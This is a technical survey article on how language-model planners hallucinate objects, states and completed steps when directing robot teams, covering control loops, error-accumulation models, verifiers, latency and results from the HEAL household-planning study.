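# Hallucination and other language-model errors in the closed-loop control of robot teams and other multi-agent systems

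## How a language model controls several agents, and what can go wrong

A large language model, best known for its use in chatbots, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In the early 2020s, roboticists began using these models to direct robots. A person gives an order in ordinary words, the model turns it into steps, and other software carries out the steps. Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024), in *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics*, sort this work by where language is used in a mixed team of people and robots: in orders from people to robots, reports from robots to people, messages among the robots, and a robot's own planning.

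In robotics, the planner is the model that turns a task and a description of the scene into actions or subtasks. It usually works in a closed loop, a cycle in which the system observes, decides, acts, and observes the result before deciding again. An agent is anything in that system that observes and acts, whether a robot or a program. When the planner makes a mistake, an agent acts on it and changes the surroundings that every other agent then observes. These mistakes arise in ordinary use, without an attacker.

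In one example from *HEAL*, a study of planners for household robots (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a user orders a robot to put the knives in the dishwasher, but the home has no dishwasher. Suppose two robots share the job. The first is in the kitchen, where the knives lie on the counter. The second is in the next room and cannot see the kitchen. Both have wheels and an arm.

### The control loop

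Each turn of the loop begins with cameras and depth sensors, which record only part of the scene. The kitchen robot, for example, cannot see inside a closed cabinet. Perception software then turns the recording into text, or text with images, which the planner can take as input. In the set-up that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, each entry in the scene description lists an object, its current state and the states it could take. A cabinet might be listed as closed, with "open" and "closed" as its options. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system for teams of dissimilar robots, uses a scene graph. The graph records each piece of furniture, its position and at least one spot where a robot can stand to reach it, and the software updates it as doors open and new objects turn up.

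The planner receives this description together with the user's order, a short history of actions and results, and any messages from other agents. It commonly outputs either the next action or a goal in formal notation, such as the knife being inside the drawer, which other software breaks into actions. A DynaHMRC planner picks one action at a time from a list that fits the robot's body. A mobile robot with an arm can navigate, open, pick up, place, shift its base, communicate or wait, while a drone's list has no "open".

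To carry out an instruction such as "Pick up the knife", conventional robotics software computes a path for the wheels, a grasp for the fingers and a trajectory for the arm, which the motors then execute. Afterwards the system reports the outcome to the planner in words. In DynaHMRC, a failure message gives the cause: the gripper already holds something, the object is out of reach, or the target does not exist in the scene graph. The system adds the message to the history, and the loop starts again. The history for ordinary planning covers only the most recent steps, so an old correction can drop out of it.

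Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of errors in such systems, write the loop as a set of equations. Let $s_t$ be the true state of the world at step $t$, let $g$ be the user's goal, and let $b_t$ be the belief state, the running record that the system keeps because it cannot observe $s_t$ directly. The core of the loop is then

$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g), \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t).$$

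The plan $p_t$ depends on the record $b_t$ and the goal, and the action $a_t$ depends on the record and the plan, but what happens next depends on the true state. A dishwasher that exists only in the record can therefore shape every plan while the robots act in a kitchen that has none. The error can be corrected only at the end of the loop, when a new observation updates the record. Because $b_t$ is an input to $b_{t+1}$, an invented object can persist until an observation contradicts it and the update takes the contradiction into account.

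### One planner or several

*IMR-LLM* (2026), a paper on industrial robots, distinguishes centralized planning, in which a single model plans for the whole team, from decentralized planning, in which each robot has its own model and the robots exchange information about their capabilities and observations in dialogue. In the flat, a central planner would receive both robots' scene descriptions and write both robots' actions. Two separate planners would each receive one description, plus whatever the other robot sends.

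*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams in a simulated household, distinguishes two ways for agents to exchange messages. In broadcast, each agent sends one message to all the others before it acts. In discussion, the agents take turns sending messages and may add a round if they have not agreed. The benchmark also has a centralized mode, in which one agent collects the workers' reports and assigns the actions. Many systems combine messaging between agents with central control. In RoCo, as *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) describes it, each robot's model deliberates, but one central motion planner plans the trajectories of all the arms. After DynaHMRC's robots elect a leader, it sends all of them a division of labour, but each robot plans its own actions.

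Neither central nor separate planning works better on every task. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 240 simulated household tasks with teams of two to four agents. The success rate, the share of trials in which the team completes the whole task, averaged 48.0% across four models with a central planner, 39.6% with separate planners that could send messages, and 36.7% with separate planners that could not. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6-sol, reached 84.8% on the full benchmark with central planning. Yu and colleagues report the opposite for tasks that change midway. When the target object changed at the fifth step, their decentralized system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 71% of runs, against 41% for COHERENT, a centralized system. Yu and colleagues were testing their own design, but the two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues gave the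 central planner every agent's observations and history, which helps as long as the model can use them all. Liu and colleagues found that central leadership helped most models in teams of two and levelled off sooner than broadcast as teams grew.

The planner's position also determines how an error reaches the rest of the team. A central planner concentrates computation and communication in one place, and *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that its failure can affect the whole team. Yu and colleagues trace one such failure in a COHERENT run in which three robots had to put a book, a fork and a bar of soap in a tray. By step 9, the central record listed a tube of toothpaste as progress, although it was not part of the task. Once the soap was in the tray, the record held three objects, and from step 19 to step 26 the coordinator repeatedly ordered the robots to wait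 or declared the task complete. It asked for the fork only at step 27, and the run reached its 30-step limit without the fork in the tray. The designers of a rival system selected this single run, but it shows how one wrong entry in the central record idled three robots without any robot having to persuade another.

When agents have separate planners, one agent's error can affect another through a message or through the room they share. The most damaging erroneous message is probably the false completion report, in which an agent says a task is finished when it is not. Liu and colleagues observed teams that stopped early because of one. Errors can also spread through the room because one agent's action can change whether another agent's action is valid, useful or efficient. Chen and colleagues call tasks with this property coordination-coupled. For example, if the kitchen robot puts the knives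 away in the wrong place, the second robot's search for them fails even if the two never communicate.

### Hallucination in a chat and in a plan

Researchers on chatbots mostly use "hallucination" for fluent text that contains false or fabricated claims. That definition fits plans badly, because plans are instructions, which are not true or false in the way claims are. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2024), a review of large general-purpose models that make decisions, therefore proposes a wider definition. A plausible-looking output is a hallucination if it conflicts with the constraints of the setting, departs from the desired behaviour or is irrelevant to the task. What counts as a conflict depends on the job. An answer must agree with the recorded facts, a subtask in a plan must be feasible, and a control action must be one that the robot can perform.

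This definition is broad enough to count a plan with three needless trips to the sink, because such a plan departs from desired behaviour. A narrower definition is more useful for robot teams, so from here on a hallucination is content in the model's output, such as an object, a state or a completed step, that the observed environment does not support. Chakraborty and colleagues turn the part about objects and states into a test. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of objects in the scene and $S$ the set of allowed states, an output is hallucinated when it names any object outside $\mathcal{O}$ or any state outside $S$. A program can run this test without human judgement, which is why their study could measure how often planners invent objects or states.

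A person who reads a false sentence in a chat may check it, but in a robot the same content goes to software that opens grippers and turns wheels. Hallucinations can then become "concrete failures rather than incorrect text" (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Errors can also spread, because language models produce each word based on the words before it. The 2024 review cites findings that a hallucination early in an output makes later ones more likely. A planner in a closed loop also receives its own past actions as input at every turn, so a hallucination can affect many later outputs as well as the rest of the current one.

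### One invented dishwasher, from camera to second robot

Suppose the two robots plan separately and send each other messages. The kitchen robot's camera records a counter, three knives, a sink, a drawer unit and a white cabinet with its door shut. The perception software lists exactly these objects, so no error has occurred yet.

The planner now receives the list and the order to put the knives in the dishwasher. It should refuse or ask a question, but it produces a goal, "knife 1 inside dishwasher 1", and a first action, "open dishwasher 1". The invented name "dishwasher 1" has the same form as the real names, including the number.

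What happens next depends on the translation step. The software may look up "dishwasher 1" in the scene graph, find no entry and return a failure message. The error then wastes only one turn if the planner uses the message. This lookup is a simple form of grounding, which ties the model's words to objects that the agents perceive and actions that they can perform. It also acts as a verifier, a component that checks a proposed plan or a reported result and can reject it. The software may instead search the camera image for whatever looks most like a dishwasher and choose the white cabinet. Chakraborty and colleagues warn of a robot putting sharp utensils in an empty cabinet in this way, and of one pressing buttons on a bare wall.

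The planner has invented a dishwasher, but the arm puts the knives in a cabinet and shuts the door. The feedback "place succeeded" is correct for the cabinet, but the planner's history records it as a success for the dishwasher, which seems to confirm that the dishwasher exists. The next camera image doesn't reveal the error, because the counter would be clear of knives in either case.

The kitchen robot then sends a message saying that the knives are in the dishwasher and asking the second robot to start it. The second robot has never observed the kitchen. Its planner receives the teammate's report but not the scene list, which contained no dishwasher, and produces "go to the dishwasher, press start". After one cycle, both robots are working with an appliance that does not exist, and someone in the household will eventually reach into a cabinet full of loose knives.

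A central planner would write the invented dishwasher into both robots' actions at once, without needing a message. But it would also have the kitchen's scene list, and a verifier could check the actions against that list before either robot moved.

### Five types of agent hallucination

Lin and colleagues sort hallucinations by the stage of the loop where they appear. The right-hand column of the table below gives an example of each type in the flat.

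| Type | Definition | Example in the survey | In the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A plausible plan that is illogical or lacks support | A restaurant known for very spicy food, for a dinner with elders | A plan to load a dishwasher that the scene list lacks |
| Execution | A claim to have carried out a stage that never took place, through a wrong choice or use of a tool | A call to a travel tool that does not exist | A call to a "start dishwasher" function that the software lacks, and a report of success |
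| Perception | An internal observation that departs from the real surroundings | A chair "left" of a bookshelf that in fact stands to its right | A scene list that labels the cabinet "dishwasher" |
| Memory | Reliance on outdated, invented or merged records | Today's meeting in tomorrow's schedule | A dishwasher carried over from another flat |
| Communication | Inaccurate or invented information in messages between agents | "Code review", which becomes "cold", "gold" and at last "old review" | The message that the knives are in the dishwasher |

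The scheme is good for locating errors but less good for counting them, because a tally by type could record the same mistake more than once. The dishwasher in the flat began as a reasoning hallucination, became a communication hallucination when the message went out, and would be a memory hallucination by the next morning.

The survey also uses the term "hallucination" broadly. It includes misinterpretation of the user's goal, lists broken sensors among the causes of perception hallucinations, and describes agent hallucinations in general as the product of overconfidence. These faults have different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them.

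### Where hallucination stops

A misread instruction is a plan that fits the scene but pursues a goal the user did not set. A clear case would be a robot putting the knives in the drawer when the kitchen had a dishwasher. In a less clear case, Chakraborty and colleagues asked planners to turn on a washing machine in a scene that contained a bathroom and a shower but no washing machine, and one output turned on the shower. It named no invented object, so it passed the hallucination test. In another case, the order was to pick up a cat, and the output stated that there was no cat and then set the goal of picking up some clothes. "Misread" describes this case only loosely, since the output got the order right and replaced it anyway, but the case still meets the definition. A check against the list of objects will miss this kind of error, so catching it requires a comparison with the user's order.

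A planner has miscalibrated confidence when its stated or computed confidence, taken over many outputs, does not match how often it is right. This is separate from hallucination. A planner can hallucinate with low confidence, in which case a well-designed system may stop and ask, and it can be overconfident about plans that happen to be correct. For example, a planner might give a 60% chance that a cabinet front hides a built-in dishwasher. If this is true in 60% of such kitchens, the planner is calibrated. It still hallucinates if it plans to load the dishwasher as though it had seen one, but not if it plans to open the panel and look.

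Sensor faults put false content into the scene description before the planner receives it. If a smeared lens leads the detector to label the cabinet a dishwasher, a planner that uses the label is faithful to its input. Sensor faults and hallucinations are harder to tell apart when a language model does the perceiving. In physical trials, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge from visual feedback whether an action had succeeded. They list its wrong judgements as perception errors, along with incomplete object outlines and unstable grasp predictions. A wrong judgement is a hallucination under the definition above if the image was clear and the model still reported a completed step that the image did not show. If the image was too poor to decide, the fault lies at least partly with the sensor.

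In a motor fault, the plan is sound but the robot fails to carry it out, as when the gripper closes on a knife and the knife slips out. If the planner then reports the knife as stored, whether that report is a hallucination depends on the feedback the planner received. It is a hallucination if the camera image or a touch sensor showed an empty gripper, because the observation did not support the report. If the only feedback was a false "pick succeeded", the report had support, and the remedy is a better sensor in the gripper.

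### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show how errors must grow or shrink under stated assumptions, over more steps and more agents than anyone could test. Its conclusions hold only when those assumptions do. For instance, a model that treats the two robots' errors as independent no longer applies once one robot's message affects the other's plan.

In simulation, researchers can run hundreds of tasks with full knowledge of the true state and hold everything except the planner fixed. Chen and colleagues used one fixed program to execute every action, so that differences in success came from planning. This design also hides other faults. When they removed the agents' images and left only text, average success did not fall (42.3%, against 40.6% with images), because the menu of actions already named the relevant objects. A planner that chooses from such a menu has little opportunity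 to invent objects that don't exist.

Text-only experiments need even fewer resources. Some test a single planner on written scenes, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, and score the goals it writes without any robot carrying them out. Others let several models exchange messages over many rounds, which isolates how errors spread through language. Liu and colleagues object that such tests leave out the partial and changing views, collisions over space and physical limits on action that embodied teams face. An error rate measured in text is therefore a poor guide to how often robots will cause physical damage.

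Physical trials test the whole control loop, but they are slow. A typical episode in Yu and colleagues' trials took more than ten minutes, with up to 120 seconds for motion and recovery after each decision, which limits the number of runs. The causes of a failure are also harder to separate. If a knife ends up on the floor, the cause may be a wrong label, a wrong plan or a weak grip, and researchers need records from every stage of the loop to find out which.

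## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate

The simplest model of a closed loop gives the planner the same chance of error, $p$, at every step and treats the errors as independent. If a single error ruins the task, a run of $T$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^T.$$

A planner that errs on 2% of steps completes a 20-step task only about 67% of the time. If three agents with this error rate have 20 steps each and all three must succeed, the probability of success falls to $0.67^3$, or about 30%.

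If a check at each step catches and repairs 80% of errors before they do harm, the remaining error rate is 0.4% per step. One agent then succeeds about 92% of the time, and three agents about 79%.

| Steps per agent | One agent | Three agents | One agent, with check | Three agents, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 30% | 92% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.2% | 67% | 30% |

A check that removes 80% of errors lets a team run about five times as long at the same success rate. But these figures rest on assumptions that robot teams rarely meet, some of which make the results too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

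### Errors that feedback repairs

In a closed loop, an error need not ruin the task, because the planner observes the result and can try again. Suppose an error puts an agent off track, and each later step gives it a chance $r$ of noticing the error and undoing the damage. The probability of being off track then settles at

$$\frac{p}{p+r}.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $r = 0.5$, the agent has about a 4% chance of being off track. Its chance of being on track is 96% at both step 20 and step 200, so it no longer shrinks as the task gets longer. Three independent agents are all on track 89% of the time.

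The result depends heavily on $r$, which depends on whether the next observation exposes the error. If the repair chance is only 5% per step, the agent eventually spends 29% of its time off track. For an error that stays hidden, like the knives shut in the wrong cabinet, $r$ is close to zero and the model reduces to $(1-p)^T$ again.

### Errors that change later observations

The models so far assume that $p$ does not depend on earlier events. In practice, an error can lead the planner into situations it handles badly, where it makes further errors. Before language models directed robots, researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's demonstrations, had worked out how much this effect worsens performance.

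Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic result. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. The square has a simple source. A first error can occur at any of $T$ steps, and in the worst case every remaining step, of which there are up to $T$, also goes wrong.

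Some problems do reach this growth rate. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a model that predicts a sequence one item at a time and errs 2% of the time when its input is the correct previous item. When its input is its own previous output, their formula gives about 3.3 errors in 20 items, compared with 0.4 if each error stayed isolated. A language-model planner that reads its own action history is in a similar position.

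Feedback prevents quadratic growth if mistakes are recoverable and the learner has a low error rate in the situations its own behaviour produces, as well as in the expert's. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a knife left on the wrong counter, $u$ might be two steps, one to pick it up and one to put it down in the right place. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner's own behaviour produces, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to $T$ as long as $u$ stays small.

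Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, aims to meet the second condition. The learner acts, an expert labels the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Feedback at run time does not replace this training, because a failure message such as "object out of reach" helps only if the planner responds well to a history that contains failures.

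Later work showed that quadratic cost is often avoidable even without an expert on call. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models train on text with the same loss. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is of order

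$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear. If each step can earn one unit of reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly.

The older inequality still holds for a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead measure how far the learner departs from the expert over whole runs. They assume that the candidate policies include the expert's own and that the learner uses the same policy at every step. Error can still grow quadratically when the expert acts partly at random. The favourable result does not apply directly to a general language model placed in an unfamiliar flat, because the model has seen no expert demonstrations there.

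Error accumulation can be worse for models that output continuous motions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even where the effect of a small push on the robot would die away by itself. In their proof, the learner cannot determine from its demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and a correction that stabilises one destabilises the other.

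More frequent feedback can therefore do harm. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can avoid exponential growth in its errors by carrying out a sequence of actions, or "chunk", without new observations along the way. This works if the system is stable without the learner's corrections, as a robot arm often is when a conventional controller tracks its target position. A planner that picks "open" or "place" from a menu and leaves the motion to such a controller mostly faces the milder, discrete version of the problem.

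### Errors shared by agents that run the same model

Three robots that run the same language model are likely to make some of the same errors. If every robot must succeed for the team to succeed, shared errors raise the team's success rate. If the three robots always erred at the same moments, the team would complete its 20 steps 67% of the time, instead of 30% with independent errors, because the errors would fall in fewer runs. But in the runs that failed, all three robots would be wrong at once.

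Shared errors are much more harmful when agents are supposed to correct one another. If three agents vote on every step, each with a 2% error rate and independent errors, the majority is wrong on about 0.1% of steps, and all the votes in a 20-step task are right about 98% of the time. If half of each agent's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong on about 1% of steps, and the chance that all 20 votes are right drops to 81%. Adding more copies of the same model would not help much, because voting cannot correct an error that every copy makes.

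The same applies to a check that needs two approvals. If each approver misses a share $e$ of errors and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss the same error with probability

$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e).$$

If two approvers each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 12%. The 80% catch rate in the opening calculation is therefore hard to justify if the checker is another copy of the planner.

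### A bound on error amplification

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a bound on how much a team can magnify its members' errors. The amplification factor $A$ is here the probability that the team's combined result fails, divided by the probability $p$ that a single agent fails at its subtask. For $n$ agents that work separately and hand their results to a combiner that cannot spot errors,

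$$A \le n.$$

If a central agent inspects all the results and detects each error with probability $d$, then

$$A \le n(1-d).$$

Banu assumes that errors are independent across subtasks, that one surviving error makes the whole result fail, and that $d$ is the same for every subtask. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one agent failing can't exceed the sum of the agents' separate chances of failure. In Banu's example, three programs write parts of a software change, and each errs with probability 0.1. Without review, the combined change fails with probability 0.271, so $A$ is 2.71. Review that catches half the errors lowers $A$ to about 1.43.

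The bound is close to the true value only when errors are rare. The three agents in the opening calculation each fail 33% of the time and fail as a team 70% of the time, so their amplification factor is about 2.1, well below the bound of 3.

The sum-of-chances argument does not require independent errors, so $A \le n$ also holds for agents with shared errors. It holds even when one agent's error spreads to the others, because the team already counts as failed at the first error. The bound can fail when working together creates first errors that no agent would have made alone. For example, two robots may block the same doorway, or a planner may misread a history lengthened by its teammates' messages. The factor also does not measure how much damage a failure causes.

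Another limitation of the bound for central supervision is that it assumes the supervisor only removes errors. If the supervisor also makes a correct result wrong with probability $h$, the bound rises by $h/p$. In Banu's example, $h = 0.05$ raises the bound from 1.5 to 2. An error of this kind occurred in Yu and colleagues' trials, where the central record listed toothpaste as progress.

Banu compares the theorem with factors that Kim and colleagues measured for teams of software agents, 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 under central coordination. These factors pool error ratios from varied tasks, so they don't measure the quantity that the theorem bounds. If they did, both would violate the bounds, because many of the teams had only three agents. Banu claims only that the factors support the theorem's ordering.

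A second theorem by Banu concerns tasks whose steps must happen in order. When one agent hands over to another, the message cannot contain more information about the result than the sender had, and a summary usually contains less. Splitting such a task therefore adds a penalty at each handover unless the new agent contributes an observation or ability that the first one lacked.

### Irreversible actions

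A robot can recover from an error only while it can still reach the goal. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) defines this condition by working backwards from the goal. Let $\Sigma_0$ be the set of states in which the goal is met, and let $\Sigma_t$ be the set of states from which some physically possible action leads into $\Sigma_{t-1}$. An action that takes the robot out of this chain of sets is irreversible for the task, because the robot can no longer reach the goal in the remaining steps.

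This definition covers lost time as well as a broken glass. A misplaced fork is easy to fix with ten steps left but impossible with only one, so repeated waiting can make a repairable error permanent.

Let $\gamma_t$ be the policy's best chance, over all states in $\Sigma_t$, of choosing an action that keeps the goal in reach. Soh and Lim prove that

$$P(\text{success}) \le \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_T.$$

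If the opening formula counts only irreversible errors, it gives an upper limit on the chance of success. Suppose a tenth of the errors in the earlier example are irreversible, or 0.2% of steps. A run of 20 steps then avoids them 96% of the time, but a run of 200 steps avoids them only 67% of the time. Feedback delays this decline but does not prevent it, so checks are most useful just before actions that cannot be undone.

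### Action hallucination in models that move the robot directly

Soh and Lim mainly study vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and directly output the robot's motion. They call an action a hallucination if carrying it out would violate a physical or environmental constraint, such as passing through a solid object. A plan is a hallucination if it contains such an action or fails to reach the goal. This definition differs from the one used for planners above because an impossible motion need not involve a false belief about the scene. Their main proofs assume that the model has perfect information about the state, so the errors they derive come only from generating actions.

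These models typically draw random noise and convert it smoothly into an action, so that similar noise gives similar motion. If a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or the right, some noise values produce the left route and others the right. As the noise varies gradually from one group to the other, the motion must also change gradually, and at some point it runs into the island. Any such model that uses both routes therefore has a non-zero chance of producing an impossible action, however much data it is trained on.

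A second theorem gives a lower bound on the share of sampled actions that are forbidden. Let $W$ be the width of the forbidden margin around each group of safe actions, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the action changes with the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the two routes are equally likely, and $W/L$ is 0.1, then at least about 8% of sampled actions are forbidden. A model can lower this share by dropping one of the routes or by changing more abruptly between them.

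Contact tasks such as putting a plug in a socket raise a different difficulty. The safe actions there form a thin tube of radius $\delta$ around an ideal set. If the action has $d$ dimensions and the ideal set has $k$, the success probability is at most a constant times

$$\delta^{d-k} \times (\text{highest probability density in the tube}).$$

With $d-k = 3$, halving the tolerance cuts this limit to an eighth unless the model concentrates its output eight times as densely. Soh and Lim show that the model must then compress a large region of noise into a tiny region of action, map many noise values to the same action, or hallucinate. Generating the action through many small refinements lets the model compress more gradually, and the number of refinements it needs grows only logarithmically in $1/\delta$.

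They also analyse planners that propose up to $q$ complete plans and stop at the first one that a verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a bad plan with probability $f$, the risk of acting on a bad plan is at most $qf$. At $f = 0.01$, a 5% limit on that risk allows five proposals. If 30% of proposals are valid and the verifier accepts 90% of valid ones, the planner finds no acceptable plan in five tries about 21% of the time.

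Long tasks make this trade-off severe, because the share of valid plans may shrink exponentially with the number of steps. Finding a valid plan by drawing new ones at random then takes exponentially many attempts, and each attempt is another chance for the verifier to err. Soh and Lim show that the number of attempts can stay roughly proportional to the length of the task if feedback from each check multiplies the share of valid proposals. One way to do this is to check partial plans and discard whole groups of bad continuations at once.

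The theorems cover only a single policy with deterministic physics, and Soh and Lim leave perception, memory and chance events to later work. The argument about the kitchen island applies only to smooth generators, so it does not cover a language model that picks "go left" from a list. Soh and Lim recommend such a discrete choice as a remedy, but they note that the planner then has to avoid hallucinations.

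### What stability would require

Control engineers use input-to-state stability to analyze whether errors build up. A system has this property if its deviation from the target stays within a limit set by the starting error, whose effect fades over time, and the size of the disturbances. For example, suppose that at each step a robot's position error shrinks by 20% and a disturbance then adds at most 1 cm. In the long run, the error settles to no more than $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ cm.

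Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, treat hallucination as a disturbance of this kind. In their model, the language model works as a slow supervisor that sets the targets, limits or modes of a fast conventional controller. They write its output as

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the ideal setting and $\delta$ is the model's error. If the fast loop is input-to-state stable under the ideal setting, and if small errors in the setting cause only small errors in the motor command, then a limit on $\delta$ gives a limit on the robot's deviation. The limit also grows with the time between calls to the language model, because the controller holds the last setting until a new one arrives. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem".

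The template lacks a limit on $\delta$. A language model can assign wrong outputs probabilities as high as those of correct ones, so Du and Chan conclude that these probabilities do not reveal its true error rate. They found almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop. Even a limit that holds with high probability would not solve the problem. If each call has a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, a run of 20 independent calls has about a 33% chance of exceeding it at least once, as in the opening calculation.

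Another reason invented objects fit the template poorly is that an imaginary dishwasher is not a small distance from a real drawer, whereas an arm that aims 1 cm to the left of the drawer has made only a small error. Stability keeps the arm's motion close to its target, but a stable arm can still move the knives into the wrong cabinet, so a separate check has to establish that the target is right.

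In a team, the supervisor may also change who communicates with whom or what role each robot has. Such changes can affect whether the agents converge on a shared state, and Du and Chan found that researchers almost never prove convergence. Classical results on agreement assume that agents exchange numbers, and nobody has yet extended these results to agents that exchange sentences.

A smaller line of research applies control theory to the language model itself. The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes studies that treat the model as a dynamical system whose internal states an outside controller might observe and steer. This approach would try to reduce $\delta$ at its source.

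### Slow inference and stale observations

A planner's observation can become outdated while the model computes its answer. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, define action age as the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect, including any wait after the model has answered. An action that suited the observed scene can be wrong by the time it takes effect. In one of their test games, a snake could safely turn left, but the model took 824 milliseconds to choose that turn and the game advanced every 667 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved down, and turning left killed it.

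Pan and colleagues compared two models on six types of game, first with the game paused during each response and then with it running. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, which takes about half a second, in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. No model in the comparison averaged above 16.62, so speed alone was not enough to score well. These were single agents in fast games, so slow responses would do less harm to a robot that can stand still while it waits.

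*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) added the same effect to simulated emergencies by converting computing time into elapsed time in the simulation. Its remedy pairs quick reflex actions with a language model that reviews them in the background. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) lists other remedies, which give the model a record of recent observations or let a fast component edit the slow model's actions.

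Planning actions in chunks can also cover the delay, up to a point. *DynamicVLA* (2026), a paper on robots that handle moving objects, describes a model that plans 20 actions at a time and needs about six control steps to compute them. The system discards the first six actions as outdated and carries out the rest while it computes the next chunk. The success rate held steady with up to about four extra steps of delay. Beyond that, the robot ran out of valid actions before the next chunk arrived, and the success rate fell. Longer chunks would tolerate more delay, but the robot would also act for longer on old observations.

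The other robots keep working during the delay, so the scene changes even in an otherwise quiet room. At half a metre per second, a robot travels 9.5 metres in 19 seconds. In that time it could empty the drawer that its teammate is about to search. A verifier that checked the planned search against the old scene description would approve it, so the check has to use an observation taken just before the teammate moves.

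## Experiments with a single planner: invented objects and impossible tasks

In experiments, a planner's error rate depends heavily on whether the scene contains what the task needs, although the calculations above treat it as fixed. When everything needed was there, 1.5% of the objects named by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, were absent from the scene, compared with 37.6% when the scene had nothing to do with the task. These results come from HEAL, the source of the missing dishwasher example, in which Chakraborty and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 2,574 prompts that they had altered to create mismatches between the task and the scene.

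### Four ways to provoke a hallucination

The study's tasks came from an existing benchmark that covers two simulated environments. Tasks from VirtualHome describe everyday activities, such as writing an email, and leave many steps unstated. Tasks from BEHAVIOR are closer to formal goals, such as putting a modem under a table. Each model wrote formal goals from a task and a text list of objects. No simulated robot carried out these goals, so the study measures errors in planning, not their physical effects.

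Chakraborty and colleagues altered either the task or the object list in one of four ways:

- They added a distractor, an object that is not in the scene, to the task description. "Place books on the shelf" gained a warning not to bump into the printer, although the list contained no printer.
- They removed an object that the task needs from the list, such as the books in an order to pack books into a carton.
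- They renamed the objects in the list, so that a bucket became a pail.
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so that the scene contradicted the task. An order to put soap in the washing machine might come with a list that contains only a table and a plate.

The original plan is still correct when the change is a distractor or a new name. When an object is missing or the scene is contradictory, the study counts an empty plan or a refusal as correct. Missing objects account for 1,260 of the prompts, and the other three changes account for 438 each.

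The study's main measure is the object hallucination rate:

$$C_O = \frac{\text{objects named in the output that the scene lacks}}{\text{all objects named in the output}}.$$

A plan that puts a real plate and a real cup in an imaginary dishwasher scores one third, because one of its three objects is invented. The 37.6% for Llama-3.3-70B is therefore a share of the objects in its plans, not a share of faulty plans. A second measure is the share of objects known to be absent that appear in the output anyway. For Llama-3.3-70B, this was 60% when the scene contradicted the task.

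The table gives the object hallucination rate in VirtualHome, in per cent, for eight of the models.

| Model | Unaltered prompt | Distractor | Removed object | Renamed object | Contradictory scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
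| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The models look almost equally safe on unaltered prompts, but they differ much more on contradictory scenes, where Gemini 2.0 Flash is at 6.0% and most of the others are above 35%.

Larger models had a greater advantage in ignoring distractors than in recognising impossible tasks. Llama-3.3-70B had half the hallucination rate of the smaller Llama-3-8B when a distractor was present, but the two rates were almost equal when the scene was contradictory.

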